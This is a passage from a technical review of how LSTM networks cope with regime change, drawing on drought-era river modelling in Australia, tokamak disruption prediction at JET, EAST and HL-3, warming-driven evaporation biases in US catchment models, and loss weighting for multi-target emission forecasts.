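The index's median was 0.15 in training and 0.04 in testing, which they describe as advantages of 15% and 4%. Since the denominator is the sum of the two errors, these values mean that the LSTM's squared error was 26% below WAPABA's in training and 8% below in testing. The share of catchments in which the LSTM had a similar or higher NSE fell from 89% to 69%.

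Ordinary overfitting, rather than the drought, may explain some or all of this fall, because a flexible model nearly always has its largest lead on the data it was fitted to. An LSTM with four inputs and ten hidden units has about 600 weights, and no catchment had more than 564 training months. WAPABA has only five parameters, so it is far less able to fit the peculiarities of its record. Separating overfitting from the effect of the new regime would require a score on wet years withheld from training, which the main comparison lacks. The team tried reserving a fifth of the training data to decide when to stop training, but found no apparent benefit.

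The LSTM failed outright much less often than WAPABA. Eleven WAPABA models fell from an NSE above 0.5 in training to below −0.5 in testing. The LSTM did better in all eleven catchments, with an NSE above 0.5 in four of them. Only one LSTM had such a drop, in one of the same eleven catchments. From this, Clark and colleagues conclude that the LSTM generalises better to new conditions.

Part of the explanation may be that the LSTM's simulated flows varied less than the observed ones, while WAPABA's varied more. Observed flows in a dry river have little variance, so a few large overestimates can make the NSE strongly negative. The upper limit on an LSTM's output is a handicap in floods but does no harm in a dry river.

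### An error that both models share

The typical LSTM overestimated mean flow in the test period by 7% and the typical WAPABA model by 10%, and the errors tended to occur in the same catchments. The models have so little in common that the shared error is unlikely to come from the internal workings of either. The LSTM starts each prediction from an empty state and six months of weather, whereas WAPABA runs continuously through the record and has a groundwater store that can take up to ten years to drain. If the LSTM's short window were the only cause of the overestimate, WAPABA should not have shared it, but its bias was larger.

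The shared loss function is not a good explanation either. Minimising the absolute error of a transformed flow steers a model towards the median, which is below the mean for river flows because a few of them are very large. The simulated mean should therefore be too low, and both models did underestimate mean flow in most catchments in the training period. The typical error thus changed sign between the two periods.

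Both models use the same data and assume that the 1950–1995 relation between rainfall and runoff still held. If a smaller share of the rain became runoff after 1996, both would overestimate runoff by similar amounts in the same places.

The bias could also have arisen without any change in the rivers. Both models overestimated low flows, and months with low or no flow rose from 18% of observations in the training period to 27% in the test period. That alone would cause some overestimate of the mean. Clark and colleagues attribute the bias to the drier test period, as earlier studies of river models had done, but do not test whether the rivers' response changed. Their medians also cover the whole continent, including catchments outside the drought region. The Victorian results are therefore firmer evidence that the response changed, while the error of the Australian LSTMs is consistent with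 such a change.

### Swiss snow and a simulated river in Iowa

The LSTM has done less well in other comparisons. *Evaluating the long short-term memory (LSTM) network for discharge prediction* (Natel de Moura, Seibert and Detzel, 2022, Hydrology Research) compared an LSTM with two versions of the HBV model in simulating daily flow in six Swiss catchments influenced by snow. The study tested the models under constant and changed climate conditions and varied the number of years in the calibration record.

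The LSTM fitted the flows much better than HBV in calibration, but its fit dropped considerably in validation and was only as good as HBV's or worse. HBV needed less data, while longer records made the LSTM more robust. With the longest records, the LSTM coped with a period drier than its training period.

The disagreement with the Australian study is smaller than it looks, because robustness here means a small drop in performance from calibration to validation. A model whose NSE falls from 0.95 to 0.75 is less robust than one whose NSE falls from 0.80 to 0.75, but the two are equally accurate in the later period. In both studies the LSTM lost most or all of the lead it had in training. How much of the lead remained is still an open question, on which the 496 Australian catchments are better evidence than six, although they cover monthly flows in a mostly dry country with little snow. Longer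 records also helped in Australia, where the median NSE of both models rose with the number of training months.

In *Exploring the Applicability and Reliability of Machine Learning tools in Streamflow Forecasting*, a master's thesis at the University of Manitoba, Lewkebandara (2025) used a physically based model of the Turkey River in Iowa to simulate flows under a stationary climate and under climates with changing rainfall. LSTMs predicted the flows very well in the stationary case but showed biases when the rainfall regime changed.

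In such an experiment, the simulator computes flow from rain. As long as its equations and parameters stay fixed, the response of flow to rain cannot shift as it did in Victoria, so any bias comes from the network, its training data or information missing from its inputs. A biased LSTM in a new climate therefore does not prove that the river has changed. The Australian case is stronger evidence of change because a water-balance model made the same error.

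### A new wall in the Joint European Torus

Fusion engineers sometimes change a tokamak's operating regime on a known day, whereas a drought begins gradually and hydrologists disagree about its dates. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine a very hot ionised gas, the plasma. Its operators run it in shots of about one to forty seconds and group the shots into campaigns. Occasionally a shot ends in a disruption, in which the plasma abruptly loses confinement and deposits its energy on the inner wall. If a predictor raises an alarm early enough, the operators have time to inject gas and soften the impact.

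Kates-Harbeck, Svyatkovskiy and Tang (2019), in *Predicting disruptive instabilities in controlled fusion plasmas through deep learning*, trained an LSTM for this task. Every millisecond, it receives measurements such as plasma current, density and radiated power and outputs a score for the danger of a disruption. Unlike the river networks, it has no fixed window and carries its internal state forward from the start of the shot, for about 10,000 steps. Some versions add convolutional layers (which apply one small filter at every position) to summarise how temperature and density vary from the centre of the plasma to its edge.

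The team scored predictors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a predictor's highest output is larger in a randomly chosen disruptive shot than in a randomly chosen non-disruptive one, counting only outputs at least 30 milliseconds before the disruption. A perfect predictor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

The change of regime occurred at the Joint European Torus (JET) in England, where operators replaced a carbon inner wall with a beryllium one to resemble the wall planned for ITER, a much larger international reactor. The researchers trained on 2,894 shots with the carbon wall, of which 7% ended in disruptions, and tested on 1,191 shots with the new wall, of which 15% did. They also used shots from DIII-D, a smaller American tokamak. For comparison, they fitted several older machine-learning methods, of which gradient-boosted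 trees performed best. The table gives the AUC for the version of the network that uses only single-valued signals, without profiles across the plasma.

| Training shots | Test shots | Trees | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| JET, carbon wall | JET, early campaigns with the new wall | 0.893 | 0.952 |
| JET, carbon wall | JET, later campaigns with the new wall | 0.880 | 0.923 |
| JET, later campaigns with the new wall | Other shots from the same campaigns | 0.951 | 0.952 |
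| DIII-D | JET, early campaigns with the new wall | 0.616 | 0.817 |
| DIII-D and 21 JET shots with the new wall | JET, early campaigns with the new wall | 0.851 | 0.879 |

The second and third rows approximate the comparison of $E_{12}$ with $E_{22}$, which separates the effect of early training from the difficulty of the later period. Both training sets had between 2,500 and 2,900 shots. On the later campaigns, training on the old wall instead of the new one lowered AUC by about 0.03 for the LSTM and about 0.07 for the trees. The true drop is probably a little smaller, because the researchers split the later shots at random, so neighbouring shots with similar settings could end up in both the training and test sets. They estimated that AUC ordinarily varies by about 0.01 between training runs.

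The LSTM thus held up well when the wall changed, and better than the trees. Memory may be the reason, since the trees received summaries of the last 32 milliseconds, while the LSTM could follow a whole shot. In one JET shot, the power radiated from the plasma core rose slowly for about a second before the disruption. The LSTM raised the alarm hundreds of milliseconds ahead, while the trees missed the disruption. Such a slow trend may also depend less on the wall than a signal's exact level does. The extra memory brought no advantage when training and test shots came from the same campaigns.

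If the new wall raised the predictor's output equally in every shot, the AUC would not change, but an alarm with a threshold chosen on old-wall shots would go off far too often. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues found that thresholds chosen on the training shots transferred well for the LSTM and poorly for the trees.

Adding 21 shots from the target machine, JET, 5 of them disruptive, to the DIII-D training data raised the LSTM's AUC from 0.817 to 0.879, or from 0.836 to 0.911 for the version with profiles. This is strong evidence that a few examples help a predictor move to another machine. The shots were not added to the carbon-wall data, so the result does not measure how much they would help after a change of wall on one machine, where there was less to gain. Choosing the first shots of the new campaigns instead of random ones made little difference, and the gains levelled off at about seven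 disruptive shots.

The data also contain an accidental change of regime. Around shot 156,000, the DIII-D database began to record heating power in kilowatts instead of megawatts, and the researchers did not correct for it. They divided all values by one scale, so heating power in the earlier shots appeared close to zero. They drew their DIII-D training and test shots at random from the whole range, so both sets contained both units. Under a chronological split, the network would have been tested on heating power values a thousand times larger than those it had trained on, with no change in the plasma. *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices* describes a related difficulty across machines.

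According to that 2026 paper, differences in sensor hardware, placement and noise change the distribution of the input signals, and this is one of two main reasons predictors fail on a machine they were not trained on.

### A larger fall on EAST

The Chinese tokamak EAST also received a new all-metal wall, and a partly recurrent disruption predictor did badly after the change. The predictor, described in *Disruption prediction on EAST with different wall conditions* (2024), uses a convolutional network to extract features from 43 diagnostic signals and an LSTM to follow them through time. Its training and test data came from about 10,000 shots before the upgrade. *Plasma instability events detection and disruption prediction in EAST tokamak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives its AUC as 0.97 on the old wall and 0.72 on the new one, which means that after the upgrade it ranked more than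 a quarter of the pairs of disruptive and non-disruptive shots in the wrong order.

Jia and colleagues trained a different network on 6,545 discharges from before the upgrade. Without retraining, it scored 0.986 on later discharges with the old wall and 0.965 on 546 discharges with the new wall. The network applies convolutions to 100-millisecond windows instead of using recurrence. It processes 16 groups of signals separately and learns how much weight to give each group. It also learns three related tasks, such as recognising instabilities at the plasma's edge.

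If the new wall had thoroughly changed the relation between the signals and disruptions, no network trained only on the old wall could have scored 0.965. Most of what a predictor needed was already in the old data, and the hybrid with the LSTM had learned something that did not apply to the new wall. Its many input signals may be one cause, since Jia and colleagues found that signals only weakly related to a task lowered the accuracy of networks trained on that task alone. The LSTM at JET used only about ten signals, but the two machines, walls and sets of shots all differ, so the comparison cannot show whether the number of signals caused the failure.

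Two cautions apply to the new score. Jia and colleagues knew how the earlier predictor had failed when they designed theirs, so the new wall was not a completely blind test. Over 20 training runs, the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.002 on the old wall and 0.009 on the new one. The networks differed more on the new wall because the old discharges did not fully determine how a network should behave there.

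### Raising the current on HL-3

A new tokamak changes regime continually because its operators begin with weak plasmas and raise the current and pressure from one campaign to the next. HL-3, the largest tokamak now operating in China, is in this phase. *Implementing deep learning-based disruption prediction in a drifting data environment* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports a disruption predictor that reached an AUC of 0.940 on a test campaign with 72 disruptive and 240 non-disruptive shots. The training data were scarce and came from the first two campaigns, according to Yang's 2024 conference talk, *Implementing deep learning-based disruption predictor in a shifting data environment*.

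In *Augmenting the extrapolation capability of disruption prediction to extended parameter regimes*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy changes with distance from the training range. They sorted 3,819 shots by plasma current, trained on the 2,570 shots below 520 kiloamperes, and tested on three successively higher ranges, up to 1,700 kiloamperes. They repeated this for four other quantities, including the magnetic field and the energy stored in the plasma. This is a differential split-sample test with several steps. The paper does not specify whether the network is recurrent, so the results apply to recurrent predictors only by analogy.

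The standard network's AUC fell quickly outside the training range. For current and magnetic field, it declined steadily with distance from that range. For stored energy and pressure, it stayed fairly stable up to a point and then dropped sharply. Yang and colleagues suggest that the sharp drop may reflect a transition to a different confinement mode. If so, good scores just outside the training range could not be used to predict the drop.

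A modified version lost accuracy more slowly. It first forecasts the plasma's current, shape and density 20 milliseconds ahead, then passes the difference between forecast and measurement to the disruption predictor. A network may learn which densities are dangerous at 500 kiloamperes, but a plasma can usually sustain a higher density at twice the current, so the same reading may be harmless there. An unexpected change in density is a sign of trouble at either current. The method works only while the forecasts remain accurate, and Yang and colleagues propose retuning the forecasting network on one or two shots from each new regime.

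They also used the modified predictor during live operation. Before the campaign at 1,600 kiloamperes, the training data reached only 1,150. In one shot, the predictor detected a build-up of impurities and triggered a controlled reduction of the current, so the disruption came at about 900 kiloamperes instead of nearly 1,400. In a later campaign at high pressure, its output was correct in 21 of 22 valid discharges. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 77% to nearly 100%. The operators had also deliberately approached the new conditions in small steps, which is not possible when a river enters a drought.

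## Temperature as a stand-in for evaporation in a warming climate

Evaporation takes energy, most of which comes from sunlight. Sunny seasons are also warm, so a network can use temperature to predict how much water a catchment loses to the air. This works as long as temperature and sunlight rise and fall together. Greenhouse warming raises temperature without a matching increase in sunlight. The network may then overestimate the loss, because in its training data higher temperatures came with more sunlight.

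This can happen even if the river's physics stays the same and every input stays inside its training range. With 4 °C of warming, a 15 °C day in April becomes a 19 °C day. The training record contains many 19 °C days, but most were in June, when the sun is stronger.

### How a correlated input gains weight

Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, calculated the correlation between daily temperature and sunlight in 531 US catchments and found a median of 0.85. A linear example shows what such a correlation does to a fit. Let $r$ be sunlight and $T$ temperature, both standardised, with correlation $\rho$. Suppose that the water loss equals $r$ exactly and that temperature has no effect of its own. The model receives $T$ and a reading of $r$ that contains independent error of variance $\nu$. With unlimited data, the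 weights with the smallest mean squared error are

$$w_T = \frac{\nu\rho}{1+\nu-\rho^2}, \qquad w_r = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1+\nu-\rho^2}$$

For $\rho = 0.85$ and $\nu = 0.2$, temperature gets a weight of 0.36 and sunlight 0.58. Temperature partly corrects the errors in the sunlight readings, which lowers the mean squared error from 0.167, the best achievable with sunlight readings alone, to 0.116. Any test on data from the same climate would therefore favour the model that uses temperature.

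Suppose that the climate warms by 4 °C, that daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 10 °C, and that sunlight does not change. The true loss stays the same, but the predicted loss rises by 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.14 standard deviations, every day. The mean squared error rises only to 0.137, so the model that uses temperature would still score better in a test on the warmed years. But its daily errors no longer cancel, and over a year they add up to a large error in the water balance.

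With perfect sunlight readings ($\nu = 0$), the best weight on temperature is zero, and the warming is a harmless covariate shift. An estimate of that weight from a finite record would still be imprecise, because the correlation between temperature and sunlight multiplies its variance by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, or 3.6. With imperfect readings, the warming is concept drift for the network, because the average evaporative loss at a given temperature and sunlight reading changes even though the physics does not.

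### More runoff from a warmer California

Wi and Steinschneider first tested networks for this kind of fault in 2022. They fitted an LSTM and three physical river models to 15 catchments that drain into California's Central Valley. They then raised the temperatures of the test years by 1, 2, 3 and 4 °C and left precipitation as observed. Warmer air should evaporate more water, so a smaller share of the precipitation should reach the rivers.

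All three physical models behaved this way in every catchment, but in six of the 15 the LSTM predicted that the share would rise with warming. On the Feather River, the physical models predicted a loss of 16 to 26 mm of annual flow per degree of warming, while the LSTM predicted a slight gain.

The LSTM was the most accurate model on the unaltered test years, with an average NSE of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for the best physical model, Sacramento. It still averaged 0.79 when retrained on the 15 coldest years and tested on the 10 warmest, so this harder test did not reveal the fault either. Warm years in the record differ from cold ones by much less than 4 °C, and they keep most of the usual links between temperature and other weather variables.

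Wi and Steinschneider tried two fixes. Training the LSTM to predict a physical model's evaporation as well as river flow did not help. The LSTM reproduced the Sacramento model's evaporation almost perfectly, but its flow predictions did not become consistent with that evaporation. Supplying Sacramento's evaporation as an input removed every rise in the runoff share, but evaporation from the other two physical models made such rises more common. The second fix therefore depends on how realistic the supplied evaporation is.

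An LSTM trained on 531 catchments across the United States did better. Its predicted runoff share rose with warming in only 27 of them, about 5%, all in the West. Seventeen of the 27 contain permanent snow or ice, which could raise the flow temporarily as it melts, though it covers more than 1% of the area in only nine. Others are in southern California and Arizona, where snow cannot explain the increase.

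### One warming, two estimates of evaporation

The 2022 test checked mainly whether runoff moved in the right direction. The 2024 study checks how far it moves, using two formulas for potential evaporation, the amount that would evaporate if the ground never ran short of water. The first, by Hamon, uses only the hours of daylight $D$ and the temperature $T$ in degrees Celsius:

$$\mathrm{PET}_{\mathrm{H}} = 1.2 \times 29.8\, D\,\frac{e_s(T)}{T + 273.2}$$

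Here $e_s$ is the vapour pressure of saturated air, which climbs steeply with temperature. The second, by Priestley and Taylor, starts from the energy available:

$$\mathrm{PET}_{\mathrm{PT}} = 1.1\,\frac{\Delta(T)}{\Delta(T)+\gamma}\,\frac{R_n}{\lambda}$$

The ratio $R_n/\lambda$ is the depth of water that the net radiation could evaporate, $\Delta$ is the slope of the vapour pressure curve, and $\gamma$ is nearly constant. Temperature affects the estimate mainly through the fraction $\Delta/(\Delta+\gamma)$, which cannot exceed 1.

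The two formulas give similar averages in the present climate, but Hamon's is more sensitive to warming. From 10 to 14 °C, its estimate rises by about 28%, while Priestley and Taylor's rises by about 10% if net radiation stays the same. Earlier studies had found that temperature-based formulas exaggerate the drying effect of warming, so Wi and Steinschneider treated the smaller response as more realistic.

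The experiment covered 212 catchments that drain into the Great Lakes and the Ottawa River:

1. They trained an LSTM on 141 of the catchments, using daily weather from 2000 to 2010, and kept 71 catchments and the years 2011 to 2017 for testing. They also calibrated three physical models: HBV, Sacramento and HYMOD.
2. They fitted every model twice, once with each estimate of potential evaporation as an input.
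3. They added 4 °C to every daily temperature, recalculated potential evaporation with the matching formula, and left rain, sunlight, humidity and wind unchanged.
4. They ran the fitted models on the altered weather and compared the average flow with that of the unaltered run.

They also fitted two LSTMs with built-in physical rules, shown in the last two rows of the table. The NSE values are medians for the 71 unseen catchments in the later years, and the losses are medians over the 141 training catchments.

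| Model | NSE, 2011–2017 | Flow lost at +4 °C, Hamon | Flow lost at +4 °C, Priestley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three physical models | 0.47–0.50 | 17–25% | 6–9% |
| LSTM | 0.68 | About 20% | 20% |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.65 | Less than the physical models | More than the physical models |
| Mass-conserving LSTM with evaporation cap | 0.66 | Close to the physical models | Close to the physical models |

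The physical models simulated much less water loss when potential evaporation rose less. The two versions of the LSTM simulated about the same loss, although one received a much smaller rise in potential evaporation. The LSTM's response therefore came almost entirely from the temperature inputs.

The problem did not show in the historical scores. The LSTM had the highest NSE on catchments and years that it had not been trained on. This comparison somewhat favours the networks, because the physical models had to use parameters from neighbouring catchments. When calibrated directly on the 71 catchments, the physical models scored slightly higher than the networks, which had no flow data from those places. The scores also hardly changed with the choice of formula, so the historical record could not show which formula would remain accurate in a warmer climate.

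### Warm places are also sunny places

The Great Lakes catchments cover a limited range of climates, so Wi and Steinschneider tested whether a network also trained on warmer places would do better. They ran the 531-catchment LSTM, which receives temperature, sunlight and vapour pressure instead of potential evaporation, on 29 catchments in the Great Lakes basin, again with 4 °C of warming. It lost a median of 25% of the flow, more than the regional LSTM.

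In a comparison of pairs of US catchments with nearly equal precipitation, catchments that were 4 °C warmer than their partners had about 20% lower flow on average and about 20% higher potential evaporation. But the warmer catchments also received about 9% more sunlight. With sunlight held constant, 4 °C of warming would raise potential evaporation by only about 11.5%. The network seems to have learned the whole difference between warm and cool places and attributed too much of it to temperature.

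This weakens the case for training on many catchments. A model can use what it learned from warm catchments to predict a warming one only if warm and cool catchments differ in the same way as the warming catchment's future and present. If two causes vary together from place to place as well as over time, adding catchments cannot separate their effects.

The larger network did have advantages. Its predicted shift towards earlier snowmelt was closer to that of the physical models, and its predictions stayed stable when the researchers updated each catchment's fixed climate attributes, such as mean temperature and aridity. The same update led the Great Lakes networks to predict more flow under warming at 15 to 40% of the sites. Keeping the old attributes is inconsistent with a warmer climate, but updating them can give worse predictions if the network was trained on a narrow range of climates.

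### Networks that keep account of water

A mass-conserving LSTM treats rain differently from the other inputs. Each element of its cell state is a store of water, and the gates only decide where the water goes:

$$m_t = R_t c_{t-1} + i_t x_t, \qquad c_t = (1 - o_t)\odot m_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot m_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the day's precipitation. The elements of $i_t$ add up to 1, so they divide it among the stores without creating or losing any. Each column of the matrix $R_t$ also adds up to 1, so $R_t$ can only move water between stores. The output gate $o_t$ then releases a fraction of each store as $h_t$, and the rest stays in the store. Because the stores can hold any amount of water, this network does not have the fixed output limit of an ordinary LSTM.

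The predicted flow is the sum of the releases from every store except one, called the trash cell. Water released from the trash cell leaves the catchment, mostly by evaporation. Temperature and potential evaporation still enter the gates, so the network can release more water through the trash cell on hot days, regardless of how much energy is available for evaporation. Conservation guarantees that the losses and the flow add up correctly, but it does not determine how large the losses should be.

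Wi and Steinschneider added a limit to the trash cell. With $D$ stores, of which the last is the trash cell, the flow becomes

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_{d=1}^{D-1} h_{t,d} + \max(0,\; h_{t,D} - \mathrm{PET}_t)$$

If the trash cell releases 5 mm on a day when potential evaporation is 3 mm, the other 2 mm go to the river. This version came close to the physical models with both formulas, and on the test data it was almost as accurate as the ordinary LSTM.

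The capped network also estimated evaporation better. Its trash-cell releases matched a satellite-based evaporation record about as well as the best physical models did, with a Kling–Gupta efficiency near 0.8. Without the cap, the median efficiency was 0.53 to 0.57, and on some days the network released two to five times the recorded evaporation. The satellite record is not fully independent evidence, because it also uses the Priestley–Taylor formula.

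The cap suits the Great Lakes region, where rain is plentiful and evaporation often runs close to its potential. In a dry catchment, a shortage of water usually holds evaporation far below the cap, so the cap would have little effect and the network could again let temperature drive the losses. The cap also rules out other ways for water to leave, such as underground flow to a neighbouring catchment or pumping for irrigation. *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (2025) describes a similar cap in small mass-conserving networks for 513 US catchments. Skill with the cap was low, particularly in the mountainous West, and the researchers went back to the version without it.

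*HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can conserve mass and still respond to weather in physically impossible ways. The benchmark runs a model on artificial weather, changes one thing at a time, and checks whether the response is physically possible. Five training checkpoints of one mass-conserving network closed the long-term water balance to within 0.001% of precipitation, but each failed two to six other tests. In three of the checkpoints, a wet catchment yielded only 0.1 to 0.4 mm more runoff from a 60 mm storm than a dry one.

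### Judging a projection without future observations

No one has measured these rivers in a climate 4 °C warmer, so the 20% loss can be judged too high only by comparison with other models and with theory. The theory is reasonable, but the physical models' losses depend heavily on it, and a different evaporation formula roughly tripled them. In Germany's Ems catchment, Ley, Bormann and Casper (2025) found that an established potential evaporation formula that works well in the recent climate is questionable for climate projections. Physical models can thus contain historical correlations too, although their equations make these correlations easier to find.

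The 2022 test relies on the assumption that warming alone should not increase yearly runoff. Critics could dispute this, because warming moves runoff from summer, when evaporation is high, to winter, when it is low, which could in principle increase the yearly total. Wi and Steinschneider rejected this possibility because several studies of observed flows in the United States link warming to a smaller share of precipitation becoming runoff, and because some of the increases the network predicted were in places with little snow.

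The altered weather is also artificial, because adding 4 °C without changing humidity, sunlight or rain breaks correlations that real warming would partly preserve. Some of the network's error may therefore come from input combinations that no climate would produce. Wi and Steinschneider acknowledge this and suggest climate-model output as a more realistic test. The problem matters less when comparing the two formulas. Whatever the true water loss in a warmer climate, a network that predicts the same loss for very different rises in potential evaporation has not learned how potential evaporation affects that loss.

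Martel, Brissette and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adequacy of traditional hydrological models for climate change impact studies*, are more favourable to LSTMs. They compared four conceptual models with two LSTMs on 148 catchments in north-eastern North America. The regional LSTM was trained on those catchments only, and the continental LSTM on those plus 1,000 others, many of them warmer. Under 3 and 6 °C of warming, annual flow changed more in the regional LSTM than in the conceptual models, and less in the continental LSTM than in the conceptual models.

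The continental LSTM was also the most accurate on the historical test years, with a median NSE of 0.76, compared with 0.63 for the best conceptual model. Martel and colleagues prefer it for climate studies, though they accept that without future flow data their case is mostly theoretical.

Their result contradicts the Great Lakes study less directly than it seems to. All four conceptual models calculate potential evaporation from temperature without measured sunlight, so they may exaggerate the drying, and a network that responds less could be closer to the truth. But this network also received no sunlight data, only temperature, rain and snow, so it had no direct way to separate the effects of warmth and sunlight. Martel and colleagues also cite simulations on analogue catchments, whose climate resembles the one expected in the future. If those catchments are sunnier as well as warmer,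 as the US pairs were, good results there would not show that the network had separated the two effects.

### Changing one input at a time

*Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models* (Bayati, Ameli and Razavi, 2026) examines how trained networks respond to individual inputs in the present climate. It covers 672 North American catchments where an LSTM predicted flow well. For each catchment, it extracts impulse response functions, which describe how the simulated flow changes in the days after an isolated pulse in rain, temperature or potential evaporation.

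In more than 70% of the rain-dominated catchments, a short rise in temperature increased the simulated flow even without rain. In snow-dominated catchments, the network often treated potential evaporation as a driver of snowmelt. Both rise in spring, but heat causes the melt.

Bayati and colleagues suggest several causes: seasons that make unrelated quantities move together, training on a mixture of different regimes, a tendency to learn simple shortcuts, and missing inputs. Their journal paper, *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models*, concludes that such learning can make forecasts less robust in extreme weather and under climatic shifts. Its examples include predicted increases in flow after heatwaves without rain. The same problem might explain the extra runoff that the Californian LSTM predicted under warming, though neither study tested the connection.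 In the Great Lakes, the LSTM predicted too much water loss, so the sign of a network's error may depend on the region or on how long the warmth lasts.

The HydroTuring benchmark adds a case in which the response is too weak. Li and colleagues tested the released version of a flood-forecasting LSTM with air 3 °C warmer and the same precipitation. Runoff correctly fell, but in one run by only 0.088 mm per extra millimetre of potential evaporation, compared with 0.20 mm in a simple model that conserves water exactly. The network's response was below the benchmark's minimum of 0.10 in three of five artificial weather records. It was stronger when the researchers also updated the catchment's climate attributes, so part of the network's sensitivity to climate came through those fixed inputs.

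The catchment in that test was invented, and the researchers had to use substitutes for several of the network's inputs. They point out that a bad score may reflect unfamiliar data as well as bad physics. A pulse of heat with no change in sunlight is also an unusual input, so the same may be true of the impulse responses.

Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, proposes a comparison that relies less on expectations. He statistically extracts impulse responses from observed and simulated river flows, then checks whether the simulated responses match the observed ones. These responses describe how rivers react to rain of different intensities on wet and dry ground. Extending the method to temperature would be harder, because the observed record contains the same correlation between heat and sunlight that the networks learned.

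## Forecasting several targets with unequal noise

A gas turbine emits carbon monoxide (CO) and nitrogen oxides (NOx), and an engineer can train one recurrent network to predict both. The two outputs then share most of the network's weights, and each training step adjusts those weights to reduce a combined loss. If one gas is much harder to predict, its random errors can dominate the adjustments and worsen the forecasts of the other. A target that was easy to predict in the early years may also become harder to predict after the regime changes.

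### The loss that unequal noise implies

Let $f_k(x)$ be the network's prediction of target $k$, and suppose that the observed value is $y_k = f_k(x) + \varepsilon_k$, where $\varepsilon_k$ is normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma_k^2$. The probability density of one observation is then

$$p(y_k \mid x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma_k^2}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y_k - f_k(x))^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right)$$

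Training by maximum likelihood looks for the weights that make the whole record most probable, or equivalently minimise the negative logarithm of its probability. If the noise in different targets is independent, their densities multiply and the negative logarithms add up. Apart from a constant, the average loss over the record is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k \left[\frac{\mathrm{MSE}_k}{2\sigma_k^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma_k^2\right]$$

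Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, derive this loss for networks with several outputs. It weights each target's squared error by the inverse of its noise variance. The logarithm has no effect on training when the variances are fixed, but when the network learns them, it prevents the network from shrinking the loss by making every variance arbitrarily large.

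If all the variances are equal, the logarithms are constant and the remaining term is the ordinary MSE times a fixed factor. Training on plain MSE therefore assumes that every target is equally noisy. The forecasting paper *Halo* (2026) gives the equivalent result for MAE, which corresponds to Laplace noise (more sharply peaked than the normal distribution, with heavier tails) with one constant scale.

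Standardising the targets gives each a total variance of 1, but their noise can still differ because noise is only the part of the variance that the inputs cannot explain.

### A clean target and a noisy one

Suppose a network predicts two standardised targets with noise variances of 0.1 and 0.8. A perfect model would reach an NSE of 0.9 on the clean target and 0.2 on the noisy one. Before training, when the network predicts roughly the mean of each target, both have an MSE of 1 and contribute equally to the loss. At the best possible fit, the noisy target contributes 0.8 of the summed loss of 0.9.

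The noisy target also causes most of the randomness in training. For one observation, the derivative of the squared error with respect to the prediction is $2(f_k - y_k)$. Once the prediction equals the target's expected value, this derivative is $-2\varepsilon_k$, whose variance is $4\sigma_k^2$, or 0.4 for the clean target and 3.2 for the noisy one. If both outputs depend about equally strongly on the shared weights, the noisy target causes about 89% of the variance of the noise in each training step.

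| | Clean target | Noisy target |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Highest possible NSE | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Share of the plain MSE at the best fit | 11% | 89% |
| Share of gradient noise, plain MSE | 11% | 89% |
| Inverse-variance weight, $1/\sigma_k^2$ | 10 | 1.25 |
| Share of the weighted loss at the best fit | 50% | 50% |
| Share of gradient noise, weighted loss | 89% | 11% |

With inverse-variance weights, the clean target causes most of the gradient noise. This is an improvement over equal weights because the clean target also provides most of the information. Suppose both targets depend on one shared weight $\theta$ in the same way, so that $y_k = \theta z + \varepsilon_k$, where $z$ is an input whose mean square is 1. With $n$ observations, the variance of the fitted $\theta$ is $0.225/n$ under equal weights, $0.089/n$ under inverse-variance weights, and $0.1/n$ for a network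 trained on the clean target alone. Adding the noisy target therefore more than doubles the variance under equal weights, but reduces it by 11% under inverse-variance weights.

Early stopping can go wrong in the same way, because modellers often stop training when the combined error on a validation block stops falling. Suppose that between the 20th and 40th passes through the data, the clean target's validation MSE falls from 0.20 to 0.13, while the noisy target's rises from 0.82 to 0.92 because the network starts to overfit it. The plain sum rises from 1.02 to 1.05, so the modeller keeps the earlier version and misses the clean target's improvement in NSE from 0.80 to 0.87. The weighted sum falls from 3.03 to 2.45, so a modeller using it would keep the later version. The modeller can also track each target separately and keep the best version of the network for each.

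The noise can also depend on how far ahead the network forecasts. *A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control* (2026) found that forecasts at a cement plant were reliable for about 6 minutes for CO, 9 for NOx and 15 for CO₂. The order matched how much each gas typically changed from one reading to the next. If one network forecasts all three gases for each of the next 60 minutes and every minute has equal weight, most of its loss comes from errors that it cannot reduce.

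### When the weights make no difference

If each target has its own network, the loss weights do not affect the best fit, because multiplying a loss by 10 does not move its minimum. It can, however, change the best step size for training.

Loss weights do not affect the best fit if a shared network has ample capacity and unlimited data, because the network can then predict the mean of every target for the given inputs, which minimises all the squared errors at once. They matter when the network has too few units to fit every target well, or when the record is so limited that noise in one target distorts network parameters that another target also uses.

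A reservoir computer is an intermediate case, because each output has its own column of trained weights. With ordinary least squares, weighting the targets' losses would therefore not change the fit. With the usual penalty $\lambda$ on large output weights, however, multiplying a target's loss by $w$ has the same effect as changing its penalty to $\lambda/w$. A noisy target generally needs a stronger penalty, so it is better to choose $\lambda$ separately for each output.

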